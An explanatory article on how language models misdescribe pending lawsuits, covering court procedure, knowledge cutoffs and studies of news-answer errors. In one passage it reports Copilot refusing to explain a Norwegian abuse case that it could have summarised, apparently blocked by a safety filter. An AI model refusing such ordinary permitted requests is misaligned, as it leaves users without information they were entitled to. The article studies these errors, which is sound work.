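# How language models should describe legal disputes that were unresolved when they were trained

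## What is an unresolved legal dispute, and what can a model know about it?

An unresolved legal dispute is a lawsuit, prosecution or official investigation that has not yet ended in a final decision, a settlement, or a court or agency dropping the matter. Such disputes often last for years. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text collected up to a certain date, but people keep asking them about lawsuits long after that date. A model may then describe a case as it stood a year ago, or report an outcome that never happened. Understanding why requires some knowledge of court procedure and of how models store and look up facts. The procedure described below is for US federal courts. Other systems use different names and rules, but the order is broadly similar.

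### Civil suits

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out claims against the defendant. According to the US Congressional Research Service's short guide *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* (2026), the plaintiff must show that the court has jurisdiction, plausibly allege that the defendant broke the law, and ask for a remedy. Nobody has tested the allegations at that point, so the complaint establishes only that the plaintiff made them.

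The defendant usually replies with an answer or with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the complaint would fail in law even if every fact in it were true. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues, but the denial decides very little about who should win. In the Fifth Circuit's *Mealy v. City/Parish of East Baton Rouge* (2018), a former prisoner who uses a wheelchair had sued over showers he could not use without help, and the local government tried to appeal when the trial judge let his main claims go forward. The appeals court refused to hear the appeal because such a denial generally "does not conclusively determine anything", a phrase it quoted from a 1986 ruling. When the court issued that opinion on 29 March 2018, the man's claims were still undecided in the trial court.

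A case can reach the Supreme Court before any court has tested its allegations. The National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, claiming that she had pressured insurers to drop it. The trial court denied Vullo's motion to dismiss the free-speech claims for damages, an appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court (2024), in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, sided with the association. None of the three courts decided whether Vullo had done what the complaint alleged. The justices assumed the allegations were true, writing, "If true, that violates the First Amendment." Their May 2024 ruling also left the appeals court free to reconsider whether Vullo had immunity. Anyone describing the suit today would have to look up what has happened since.

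If a case survives the motion, the parties exchange evidence, a step called discovery. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on the ground that the other side cannot win under the law given the undisputed facts. The judge may decide questions of law at this stage, but disputes about the facts are left for trial, where the plaintiff has to show that the claims are more likely true than not. Early in the case, a judge may also grant a preliminary injunction, which orders a party to do or stop something while the case runs. The order may have large practical effects, but it is temporary and does not decide the main dispute.

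According to the federal judiciary's guide for journalists, "the overwhelming majority" of suits end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement. In a typical settlement the defendant pays something without admitting liability, so the deal is poor evidence of whether the claims were true. It may also leave little trace, since the fact of a settlement "often is not a matter of public record", according to the same guide.

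A verdict or judgment decides a dispute at least for the time being, but the loser can appeal, and the appeals court may reverse. Whoever loses the appeal can ask for a rehearing and then has 90 days to petition the Supreme Court. The Court grants 50 to 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each year, according to the Congressional Research Service. So a hard-fought case often becomes final when a deadline passes and nobody files anything, which newspapers don't usually cover.

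American judges use "final decision" for a ruling that ends the case in the trial court and so allows an appeal. That sense was at issue in *Mealy*. From here on, the phrase has its everyday meaning of a decision that ordinary appeal can no longer change.

### Prosecutions and investigations

Only the government can start a federal criminal case. After an investigation, prosecutors usually take their evidence to a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether it is enough to put someone on trial. If they decide it is, they issue an indictment, which the Justice Department defines as the formal charging of a defendant with a particular crime. When the prosecutor brings the charge without a grand jury, the document is called an "information". Neither document establishes guilt. A jury may convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the defendant does not have to prove anything.

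Criminal trials are also rare. More than 90 percent of defendants plead guilty, according to the U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases* page. After a guilty plea or verdict, it is correct to call someone convicted, but the judge often passes sentence at a later hearing, and an appeals court can still overturn the conviction. The government may not appeal an acquittal or charge the person again in federal court with the same offense, so a not-guilty verdict is final as soon as the jury delivers it.

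An open investigation by a regulator, such as a financial or competition authority, shows that officials thought something was worth looking into. It can end without any announcement, in a lawsuit or charge, or in a consent decree, which is a settlement in the form of an order. Parties who settle usually admit nothing, but the background to the Vullo suit includes an exception. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Carry Guard, an insurance program that the rifle association promoted. In May 2018 two of the companies involved, Lockton and Chubb, signed consent decrees in which they admitted liability and agreed to fines of $7 million and $1.3 million respectively. It is therefore worth reading the terms of a settlement, where they are public, before saying what it conceded.

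### How a model holds facts about a case

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has little or no training text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a single date, 30 April 2026. Anthropic has often published two dates, the end of the training data and a "reliable" cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on information through July 2025, but its knowledge was best through January. The two dates are easy to confuse, and Anthropic itself appears to have done so. For the later Sonnet 4.6, it listed August 2025 as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the end of the training data, but its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gave August 2025 as the end of the training data.

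Parametric recall means answering from what training stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, without looking anything up. The weights don't contain a dated file on each lawsuit, and a model can have learned a fact but leave it out of an answer because of how the question was worded. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map, found that models that used the new map when a question named the reform mostly still used the old one when the question didn't mention it.

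Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, and answering from them. It can supply news from after the cutoff, but only if the model searches when a search is needed and finds the right page.

A system prompt is the set of instructions and facts that a developer places before every conversation. A model has no clock, so it often gets today's date from this prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page that carries the prompt in English, shows a slot for the current date and time, a reliable cutoff of the end of May 2026, and a notice about certain events of June 2026 that the model could not have learned about in training. Anthropic uses this prompt in its own apps. According to its *System prompts* page, updates to the prompt do not apply to the API, through which other companies build products on the model, so those companies have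 to supply the date themselves.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model says that each of a hundred lawsuits is "80 percent likely to be still pending", about eighty of them will be pending on the day it answers. The other twenty or so will have ended, which is consistent with good calibration.

### The case of A v. B

In an invented case, company A sues company B in March 2025, claiming that B broke a contract. In November 2025 the judge denies B's motion to dismiss. The model's training text ends in June 2026. A and B settle in September 2026, and in December 2026 a user asks the model about the suit.

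Suppose also that the last substantial report in the training text is a news story about the November ruling. This is realistic enough, because months of discovery follow such a ruling, and much of it happens out of public view, so reporters have little to write about.

Three dates now matter: the last good report (November 2025), the stated cutoff (June 2026) and the day of the question (December 2026). The model's information about the suit is thirteen months old, rather than the six months the cutoff suggests, because the model learned nothing about the suit between the last good report and the cutoff. The lack of news before June is weak evidence that nothing dramatic happened, but the model would also have seen no news if the parties had quietly settled in April 2026.

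A model's knowledge of news in general, not just of obscure lawsuits, can thin out well before its stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which their scores fell. Scores for xAI's Grok-4 fell in late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell in September 2023, although according to the paper OpenAI had stated a cutoff of July 2024. When asked directly, the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 declined in steps, averaging 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Some of the drop in the middle period may reflect refusals rather than missing knowledge, since the model declined to answer nearly half of those questions. These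 are models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a stated cutoff clearly doesn't guarantee even coverage up to that date.

Coverage also varies by source. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's "effective cutoff" for a single source by checking which dated version of its pages the model predicts best. The RedPajama models had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in their training data, but they best predicted the 2019 version. Editors keep rewriting encyclopedia articles about lawsuits, so a model could have the current version of one in its training data and still lean toward an old one. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle passages that conflict with what they know, sorts its questions by the date of the event, but also checks what each model answers unaided rather than assuming that it knows whatever came before its cutoff.

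Here is how some possible sentences about A v. B fare in December 2026.

| Sentence | True in December 2026? | Does the training text support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A sued B in March 2025 for breach of contract. | Yes | Yes |
| In November 2025 the judge denied B's motion to dismiss. | Yes | Yes |
| As of November 2025, no court had decided whether B broke the contract. | Yes | Yes |
| The suit was still pending in June 2026. | Yes | Weakly, from the lack of news |
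| The suit is pending. | No | No |
| A and B settled in September 2026. | Yes | No |
| The suit may have ended since November 2025. | Yes | Yes |

The sentences with a date and a past tense stay true. "The suit is pending" was true all summer but became false in September. The settlement sentence is true, but if a model had produced it from memory it would have been a guess, and guessing in this way would produce false reports of settlements in other cases. With retrieval, the model might find the settlement, or it might find only a court record that the case is closed, if the parties kept the deal private. That record would support only the statement that "the case ended in September 2026."

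### Five errors

Each of the errors below has a precise meaning, with an example from A v. B.

- An invented dispute is a lawsuit, charge or accusation that never existed: "B is also facing fraud charges."
- An invented outcome is a verdict, settlement or dismissal that did not happen: "A jury found for A in early 2026."
- An outdated status is a statement in the present tense, with no date, that a case stands where it no longer stands: "A's suit against B is pending."
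- A stage error is a confusion of one procedural stage with another: "In November 2025 the court ruled that B had broken the contract."
- Unwarranted doubt is treating as open a matter that a court has decided and that the model has the means to know: "It is unclear whether A's suit survived the motion to dismiss."

An invented outcome and a stage error can look alike, but a stage error exaggerates a real event. The model that reported a finding against B was overstating the November ruling, whereas the jury verdict was made up entirely. Doubt is warranted when it concerns events after the model's training text ended. For example, a model that answers from memory is right to say it does not know whether A and B have settled, because they settled after that point.

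## What do models get wrong about legal disputes, and how often?

Most of the numbers come from studies of related subjects, either general news questions or old court decisions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest news study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 "core" questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. All four can search the web. The questions came from real audience searches, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

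Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Twenty percent had a significant accuracy issue, defined as an error that could materially mislead the reader, and this figure includes misquotations. Fourteen percent lacked context that a non-expert would need.

For estimating how often an assistant would misdescribe a lawsuit, 20 percent is a better starting point than the widely reported 45 percent. Much of the 45 percent comes from bad sourcing, such as missing links or links that don't support the claim, and much of that comes from Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18 to 22 percent. The 20 percent figure is still rough. Individual broadcasters reported anything from 8 to 40 percent, and the EBU accepts that some of this spread may reflect journalists applying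 the scale differently. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

### Fast-moving stories, and two rounds of BBC tests

The EBU ranked the core questions by how often the answers had a significant issue other than sourcing. "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had the highest rate, at 48 percent, followed by a question about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, at 47 percent. The lowest rate, 9 percent, was for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The EBU concluded that assistants perform worst on fast-moving stories, intricate timelines, detailed information and topics where facts and opinions are easily mixed up, all of which a big lawsuit can involve.

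According to the EBU, assistants had trouble with rapidly developing stories even when asked about them after they had stopped developing, perhaps because early reports stay online and keep turning up in searches. The study may understate the problem. Coordinating 22 organisations meant fixing the questions well in advance, so the set probably has fewer stories that were still changing when the assistants answered.

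The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, putting 100 questions to the same four assistants. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that BBC journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of the answers. The figure was 37 percent in the BBC's own part of the 2025 study. The improvement looks real, since a gap of 14 points between rounds of 362 and 237 answers is too wide to put down to chance. Better product versions don't explain it either, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones.

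The share of answers with accuracy problems fell less, from 31 to 25 percent, and with samples of this size a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini accounted for most of the drop, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

These results are all for products from 2024 and 2025. In the second round, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Their makers have since replaced both with much stronger models, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current assistants.

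The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, including extra ones some broadcasters added. That is 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the first BBC round. A low refusal rate is good if the answers are right, but several broadcasters complained that the assistants also failed to express uncertainty in their answers. One BBC journalist wrote that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation where a good reporter would have stated the limits of what was known.

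A model can also err by refusing to answer. On 2 June 2025, Copilot declined to explain the Frosta case, in which a doctor in a small Norwegian town was then accused of abusing patients. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, had covered the case heavily, and the EBU suggests that the topic of abuse may have triggered a safety filter. Copilot could have said what stage the case had reached and dated that information.

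### "What did Marine Le Pen do?"

Only one of the core questions the EBU quotes, "What did Marine Le Pen do?", is about a court case. Le Pen leads the far-right National Rally in the French parliament. In late March 2025 a Paris court convicted her of embezzling European Parliament funds. It imposed a four-year prison term, half of it under electronic monitoring, a fine of 100,000 euros and a five-year ban from public office that took effect immediately. Le Pen appealed in April. When the broadcasters ran their test, the appeal was pending and she could not stand in the 2027 presidential election.

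A good answer needed to mention the conviction and the appeal, and ideally the ban. The EBU doesn't report how many answers did so or give an error rate for this question. In its lists of the worst and best questions, the sixth-worst had significant issues, sourcing aside, in 38 percent of answers, and the sixth-best in 18 percent. The Le Pen question is on neither list, so its rate must lie between the two. It received at most 92 answers (four assistants times 23 sets of ratings, including two from the Finnish broadcaster, which tested in two languages), so roughly 17 to 35 of them had significant issues other than sourcing.

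The EBU describes two of these problems, both of which Spain's RTVE found in answers from ChatGPT. In one, ChatGPT wrote that Jordan Bardella, a possible replacement candidate, lacked "experience", where the source had suggested a lack of "preparation". In the other, it wrote that Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics", which the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors found, lists as an example of an over-confident tone. Neither complaint concerns the appeal, so they don't show whether the assistants handled it correctly or how many answers left it out.

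On 7 July 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld Marine Le Pen's conviction but reduced her sentence, according to Xinhua's *Paris appeal court upholds guilty conviction of far-right leader Marine Le Pen* (2026). She faced three years in prison, two of them suspended and one under electronic monitoring, and the same fine. Her new ban from office was 45 months, 30 of them suspended. The other 15 months had been running since March 2025, so she could in principle stand in 2027.

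That decision was not final. By 21 July everyone convicted in the appeal trial had taken the case to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters, according to RTL's *Procès en appel du RN* (2026). LCP's *Pourvoi de Marine Le Pen* reports that the court had announced on 8 July that it might be able to rule by early April 2027, before the first round of the election. The case was still before the court on 17 October 2026, the date of the newest report, RTL's *Procès des assistants parlementaires du RN* (2026). The court planned to examine on 16 December constitutional questions raised by Le Pen and her co-defendants.

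In June 2025, it was correct to say "Le Pen is barred from running for president in 2027." That stopped being true on 7 July 2026, so a model that repeats it now makes an outdated-status error. The statement "Le Pen is appealing her conviction" was true in both June 2025 and October 2026, but in between a court had decided one appeal and Le Pen had begun another, against a different sentence. A model with no information from after June 2025 could produce this statement and be right by luck, and a test that marks answers only as true or false would give it full credit.

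### Old facts in the present tense

The EBU lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems but gives no percentage. In the best-known example, from late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

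In that last case, Copilot had information about both the death and the papacy but didn't connect them, which shows that having the newer fact doesn't ensure a model will apply it. A model could make the same mistake with a lawsuit by mentioning a settlement in one sentence and calling the suit pending in the next.

Other examples are even closer to how court cases go out of date. Asked in June 2025 why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Copilot wrote that they "are expected to return to Earth in February", although they had long since landed. The same kind of error about a lawsuit would describe a finished trial as upcoming. Asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote and left out the one held a month before the question. For the same reason, an assistant could treat an early ruling in a lawsuit as the latest one.

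Finland's broadcaster, Yle, observed that assistants often combine articles published at different times into one misleading story. Because all four assistants can search, the study cannot separate what they learned in training from what they found through search. Some errors came from old pages and others from misreading new ones, and whether search can help depends largely on which kind of error it is.

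Models can also mistake a lack of reports for evidence that something did not happen, and this mistake is easy to make with unresolved disputes. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not. A model could make the same mistake by concluding that a case is still going because it found no report of a settlement, or that prosecutors have cleared a suspect because it found no report of a charge.

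### Muddled stages

The broadcasters' reports contain no clear error about the stage a case had reached, such as calling an accused person convicted. The nearest example is about Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police reopened the investigation "following his exoneration". According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way.

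The error in dates changes what the police did. In ChatGPT's version, they looked for another culprit only after a court had forced them to act. The BBC's reviewer called the sentence "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and expected it would have led to an editorial complaint if the BBC had published it. This kind of error is hard for a reader to catch because every event in the sentence was real and only the order was wrong.

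Assistants also overstated the law. Perplexity described surrogacy as prohibited in the Czech Republic, where the law neither forbids nor permits it. Gemini wrote that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the ban covered selling and supplying them. Neither answer was about a dispute, but both errors resemble stage errors because they overstate something real.

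Models can also cause harm by saying something true. When asked about the charges in a criminal case then before a Norwegian court, ChatGPT named a young victim whom most Norwegian media had chosen not to identify. None of the five errors covers this, because the answer may have been entirely accurate.

### Doubt about a decided case

In the first BBC test, Gemini showed the opposite problem when asked whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent. It answered that this was "up to each individual to decide", although English juries had convicted her of murdering babies in her care and attempting to murder others. The answer left out the convictions, according to Nieman Lab, which quoted The Guardian's account.

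This is unwarranted doubt, because Gemini could have known about the verdicts, which were among the most widely reported in Britain for years. A reader who knew nothing of the case would have thought that no court had ruled. People may disagree with a verdict, but the answer wrongly treated Letby's guilt in law as depending on what each reader believes.

The case has since become a harder test. Letby is serving 15 whole-life terms for the murders of seven babies and the attempted murders of seven others, according to Hits Radio's *'One specific aspect' of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, an official body that can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal courts, is reviewing her conviction. On 17 July 2026 it directed London's Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, and the police opened a formal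 investigation on 21 August. On 20 November, IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reported that her lawyers had asked for an urgent review, alleging that the prosecution had failed to disclose material about an expert witness. In early December 2026 the police investigation was still open and the convictions stood.

An answer written now should mention both the convictions and the review, with the review's date. The review doesn't justify what Gemini wrote in December 2024, because a model can report a pending review without suggesting that the verdicts never happened. A model trained hard to avoid Gemini's mistake about Letby might overcorrect by stating the convictions and leaving out the review, which would also misinform the reader.

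### Tests on decided cases

Legal researchers have come closer to measuring how models handle the course of a case, though mostly with decisions made long ago. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to answer questions from memory about randomly chosen US federal cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58 percent of the time, and Llama 2 88 percent.

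The easiest questions asked which court had decided a case or who had written the opinion. Others asked whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision under review, and a wrong answer to that is an invented outcome. Harder questions asked, for example, what happened to the case afterwards or whether a second case agreed with it. Most of the models did about as well as random guessing on the question of agreement. The researchers had no answer key for some of the hardest tasks, so they asked a model the same question more than once and looked for contradictions. That method misses any error that a model repeats consistently, so the true error rates are probably higher.

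In one experiment, researchers asked models in what year the Supreme Court had overruled decisions that it has never overruled. The models often accepted the false premise and gave a year. Users often make such mistakes in their questions. In A v. B, a user might ask how much B had to pay after losing at trial, and a model that made the same error would invent a sum.

Models also did worse on trial court cases than on Supreme Court cases, and among Supreme Court cases they did worst on the oldest and newest decisions. The lawsuits people ask chatbots about are usually recent and usually in a trial court, so both patterns suggest models would do worse on them. But most randomly chosen cases are obscure, and models may do better on famous lawsuits because there is far more text about them to learn from. The models also had trouble predicting when they would be wrong, which is a failure of calibration.

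These results come from 2023 models, and a current model is unlikely to get 58 percent of such questions wrong. The pattern may last longer, because even a stronger model's training text doesn't include rulings that came after it.

*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested whether newer models could identify which decisions had overruled which in 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. A court overrules a precedent when it declares that the earlier decision is no longer good law. The models did worse on older cases than on modern ones, and they tended to rely on shallow cues rather than legal reasoning. When asked open-ended questions, they sometimes gave impossible answers in which a decision overruled a later one, though they could usually keep dates in order when the question was simple.

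That last finding fits the Copilot answer about the pope, where the model could also handle the dates in isolation but failed to apply them in a fuller answer. This suggests that quiz questions about lawsuits, such as "which came first, the settlement or the ruling?", would overstate how well models can summarize a case correctly.

Overruling is still an imperfect stand-in for a change in a pending case. When the Supreme Court overrules an old decision, the rule changes, but the people in the old case normally keep the result they had. When a lawsuit settles or goes to appeal, the situation changes for the parties themselves, and often much less is written about it. A model could therefore identify every overruled precedent in American law and still be unable to tell whether A and B had settled their lawsuit.

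### Which errors have numbers?

The EBU toolkit sorts the errors the broadcasters found into 38 types, each with a definition and usually an example or two. It gives no frequencies, and a single answer can contain several types. There are types for out-of-date information, bad chronology and over-confident tone, but none specifically for procedural stages or too much doubt. The Letby answer would fit best under omitted viewpoints, a type that includes "implying false balance". The evidence for each of the five errors used here is below.

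| Error | Nearest type in the EBU toolkit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented dispute | Fabricated facts | Individual examples, some of which led to lawsuits |
| Invented outcome | Fabricated facts | Error rates for old, decided cases from Dahl and colleagues; no rate for pending ones |
| Outdated status | Out-of-date information; inaccurate chronology | Many examples from general news in the EBU study, but no separate rate |
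| Stage error | Inaccurate chronology | The Sullivan answer, which is only a near match |
| Unwarranted doubt | Omitted viewpoint, including false balance | The Letby answer |

Of the five errors, only invented outcomes have anything close to a measured rate, and it comes from 2023 models answering questions about closed cases. The EBU's 20 percent figure for accuracy combines outdated facts, misquotations and all other inaccuracies, so it can't be divided among the five errors. A better count may still be possible, because the broadcasters saved the text of every answer. Somebody could check how many of the 90 or so answers about Le Pen mentioned that she had appealed.

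## Why does a model recall an outdated or invented outcome?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probability of tokens that followed similar text in the training data. When someone asks about the status of a lawsuit, "pending", "settled" and "dismissed" each get some probability, even if the model has never read about the case.

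Suppose that in December 2026 a model describes A's suit against B as pending. It cannot have learned of the September settlement, because its training text ends in June. If the model also describes B's motion to dismiss as awaiting a ruling, the error may have a different cause. Its training text includes a report of the November 2025 denial, so it may have learned of the ruling and still produced the older version. A user can't tell these errors apart, but correcting the first requires new information, while a better question may be enough to correct the second. Retrieved pages can also conflict with what a model has stored, but the results below concern answers from memory.

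### When the newer fact is stored but loses

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call the second kind of failure parametric temporal conflict. Their definition has two parts. Let q be a plain question, "old" the answer that was correct before a change, "new" the answer that replaced it, and "date" a phrase such as "As of 2024". A model has a conflict if

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

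and

P(new | q, date) ≫ P(old | q, date).

P(old | q) is the probability that the model gives the old answer after reading the question q. The old answer is more probable without a date, but the new one becomes much more probable when a date is included.

A model that had never seen the new fact might still meet both conditions by chance, so the researchers added a filter. They kept a fact for a given model only if the model, when given a date, assigned the new answer an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, or a probability of roughly 5 percent. Passing this low bar shows that the new answer is a plausible completion, but not that the model would give it with confidence.

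The test facts were 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, taken from the public database Wikidata. They cover heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Automatic checks ensured that each successor had directly followed the predecessor, and that the predecessor had served long enough to appear in training text. The researchers tested four small open models that had not had any chat training.

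| Model | Conflicts, among facts that passed the filter | Conflicts reversed by a date | Conflicts reversed by asking for the current fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The 61 to 81 percent in the date column is less impressive than it looks, because a conflict is by definition a case where one dated wording already brings out the newer name. The column shows how often a second, shorter wording also worked. More surprisingly, the last column shows that an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact did much worse than a date. Models with chat training might narrow this gap, since they follow instructions better.

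Missing knowledge was the bigger problem in these models. Llama failed the filter on about a third of the changes, and the smallest Qwen model failed it on more than 70 percent. All four models gave the old name a higher probability than the new one for 53 to 54 percent of the changes, but in Llama only about one in eight of those cases met the definition of a conflict. In the rest, either the new name failed the filter or adding a date didn't reverse the ranking clearly enough. So a date would not have fixed most of the outdated preferences.

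For the conflicts, the researchers also ran the dated question, copied the model's internal state at one layer, and pasted it into a run of the undated question. At the best layer for each model, this changed the answer in 72 to 85 percent of conflicts, which is consistent with the newer fact already being in the weights.

Conflicts are much harder to find without knowing the answers in advance. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state which questions would cause a conflict. It scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models also differ in the facts they get wrong. Of the 1,287 changes that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. A developer therefore couldn't use one model to list confusing lawsuits and rely on that list for the next model.

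### From office-holders to court cases

Hossain and colleagues think such conflicts could plausibly extend beyond office-holders, but they haven't tested this. They warn that their rates don't estimate how often users encounter the problem.

The mechanism probably carries over to court cases, since it doesn't depend on the answer being a person's name, but the rates may differ. An office has one holder at a time, and each new name replaces the last. In a lawsuit, most of the old facts stay true, such as that A sued B and that B asked the judge to dismiss the case. Only the description of the case's status goes out of date. Outcomes can also be worded in many ways, such as "dismissed with prejudice" or "the parties have resolved the matter", and the model's probability is divided among them.

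A new president gets far more coverage than the end of a lawsuit, which may get a paragraph or nothing. In the study, conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 6.6 to 23.5 percent depending on the model. If heavy coverage of both the old and the new fact produces conflicts, they should mostly affect famous cases, such as a prosecution of a politician. When a model gives an outdated answer about an ordinary contract suit, it is more likely that it never learned the outcome.

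### The same failure in much stronger models

*ViAdminShift*, the test built on Vietnam's redrawn map, shows a similar failure in current commercial models. Of 67 models, at least 20 could recall the reform, meaning that they gave the right new province at least half the time when the question named it. Yet on plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11 percent of answers. When the question included a month and year, six models got every answer right. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did better than most on the plain questions, but gave the new province alone only about half the time.

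The position of the date matters too. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models that had today's date in the system prompt still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of their answers. An "as of" date in the question generally worked better. With reasoning turned on, it removed these purely outdated answers in seven of eight models. This may be because models treat a date in the system prompt as the time of the conversation, but a date in the question as the period the answer should describe. "As of December 2026, what is the status of A v. B?" is therefore probably a better question than the same one without the date.

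The plain questions, however, used the names of abolished districts, so a model could reasonably have read them as questions about the old map. When the questions used post-reform ward names, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly put the new province first, but DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82 percent of the names that had also existed before the reform. Wording may have a similar effect with lawsuits. The question "What is A accusing B of?" resembles news coverage from the week of the complaint, so it may draw an answer from that period.

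### Picking the current answer but writing the old one

Multiple-choice questions can hide the problem. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces evolveQA, a test built from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. The outbreak reports are the closest to litigation because each updates an account of an ongoing event. For each of 12 models, the researchers took the correct answer from the newest documents published before that model's stated cutoff.

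The models chose the current answer in 53 to 76 percent of multiple-choice questions. When they had to write the answer, they were right 12 to 51 percent of the time and gave an outdated answer 23 to 54 percent of the time. Some of the difference comes from the format, since a model can guess among the options in a multiple-choice question. The researchers therefore also compared written answers about changing and stable facts from the same sources. On questions about Amazon's services, for example, GPT-5-mini scored 30 percent on changing facts and 55 percent on stable ones.

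For each question to which a model had written an outdated answer, they then checked its multiple-choice answer. The model had picked the current option in 32 to 45 percent of these cases, depending on the subject. Some of these picks must have been lucky guesses, so the newer fact was in the weights less often than that. Even if every correct pick reflected knowledge, more than half of the outdated answers would still come with no sign that the model had the newer fact.

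Putting the current date in the prompt generally didn't help. Dates did help in the results on office-holders, but there they fixed the period the question was about. The *ViAdminShift* comparison suggests why a general reminder of today's date does less. Nakshatri and colleagues found that adding more detail about the subject raised scores by up to 11 percent. For a lawsuit, that detail might be the court and the particular claim.

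### Why training text favors the early stages

Suppose a plaintiff files a suit three years before a model's cutoff, and the suit ends six months before the cutoff. For the first 30 months, every article describes the case as pending, and those articles stay online after it ends. Only articles from the last six months can report the outcome. So most of the training text about the case can describe it as pending, even if reporters cover the beginning and the end equally. Newspapers probably also give accusations more space than dismissals, which would increase the imbalance, though this is based on general experience of the news rather than a count of training text.

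Cheng and colleagues found direct evidence that old versions of pages accumulate in training data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and looked for copies of them in open training datasets. In the RedPajama data, over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, which helps explain why the models trained on it leaned toward 2019 versions. The old versions came mainly from general web crawls, which pick up copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. Deduplication software missed many of these copies because their texts differed slightly.

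The same study comes close to testing the effect of repetition. The Pile, a training dataset, deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched that month sharply. A model trained on a version without the repeats showed no such sharp match and fitted older pages better. This supports the idea that the version repeated most often has the most influence on a model, although the researchers measured how well models predicted text, not how they answered questions.

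The lag didn't appear for *New York Times* articles, which usually aren't changed after publication. The models' knowledge of these articles ended at about the same time as their web data. A model might therefore learn of a ruling from a news report while most of the encyclopedia text in its training data still describes the case as it stood before the ruling.

Newer open models still give answers from different years, although developers may have become better at removing old copies since the Pile (2020) and RedPajama (2023). *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested two OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts, with three wordings of each question. Some answers fitted the models' cutoff of about 2023, while others had been correct in earlier years.

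Training data is also thin for the last months before a cutoff because people haven't finished writing about them. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese text up to 1840. The researchers tested how well it predicted later histories of events before and after that date, and its predictions worsened gradually, starting with events before 1840. The court chronicles that dominate its training text for the period end in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. Similarly, encyclopedia updates, law review articles and passing mentions in later cases can appear months or years after a ruling.

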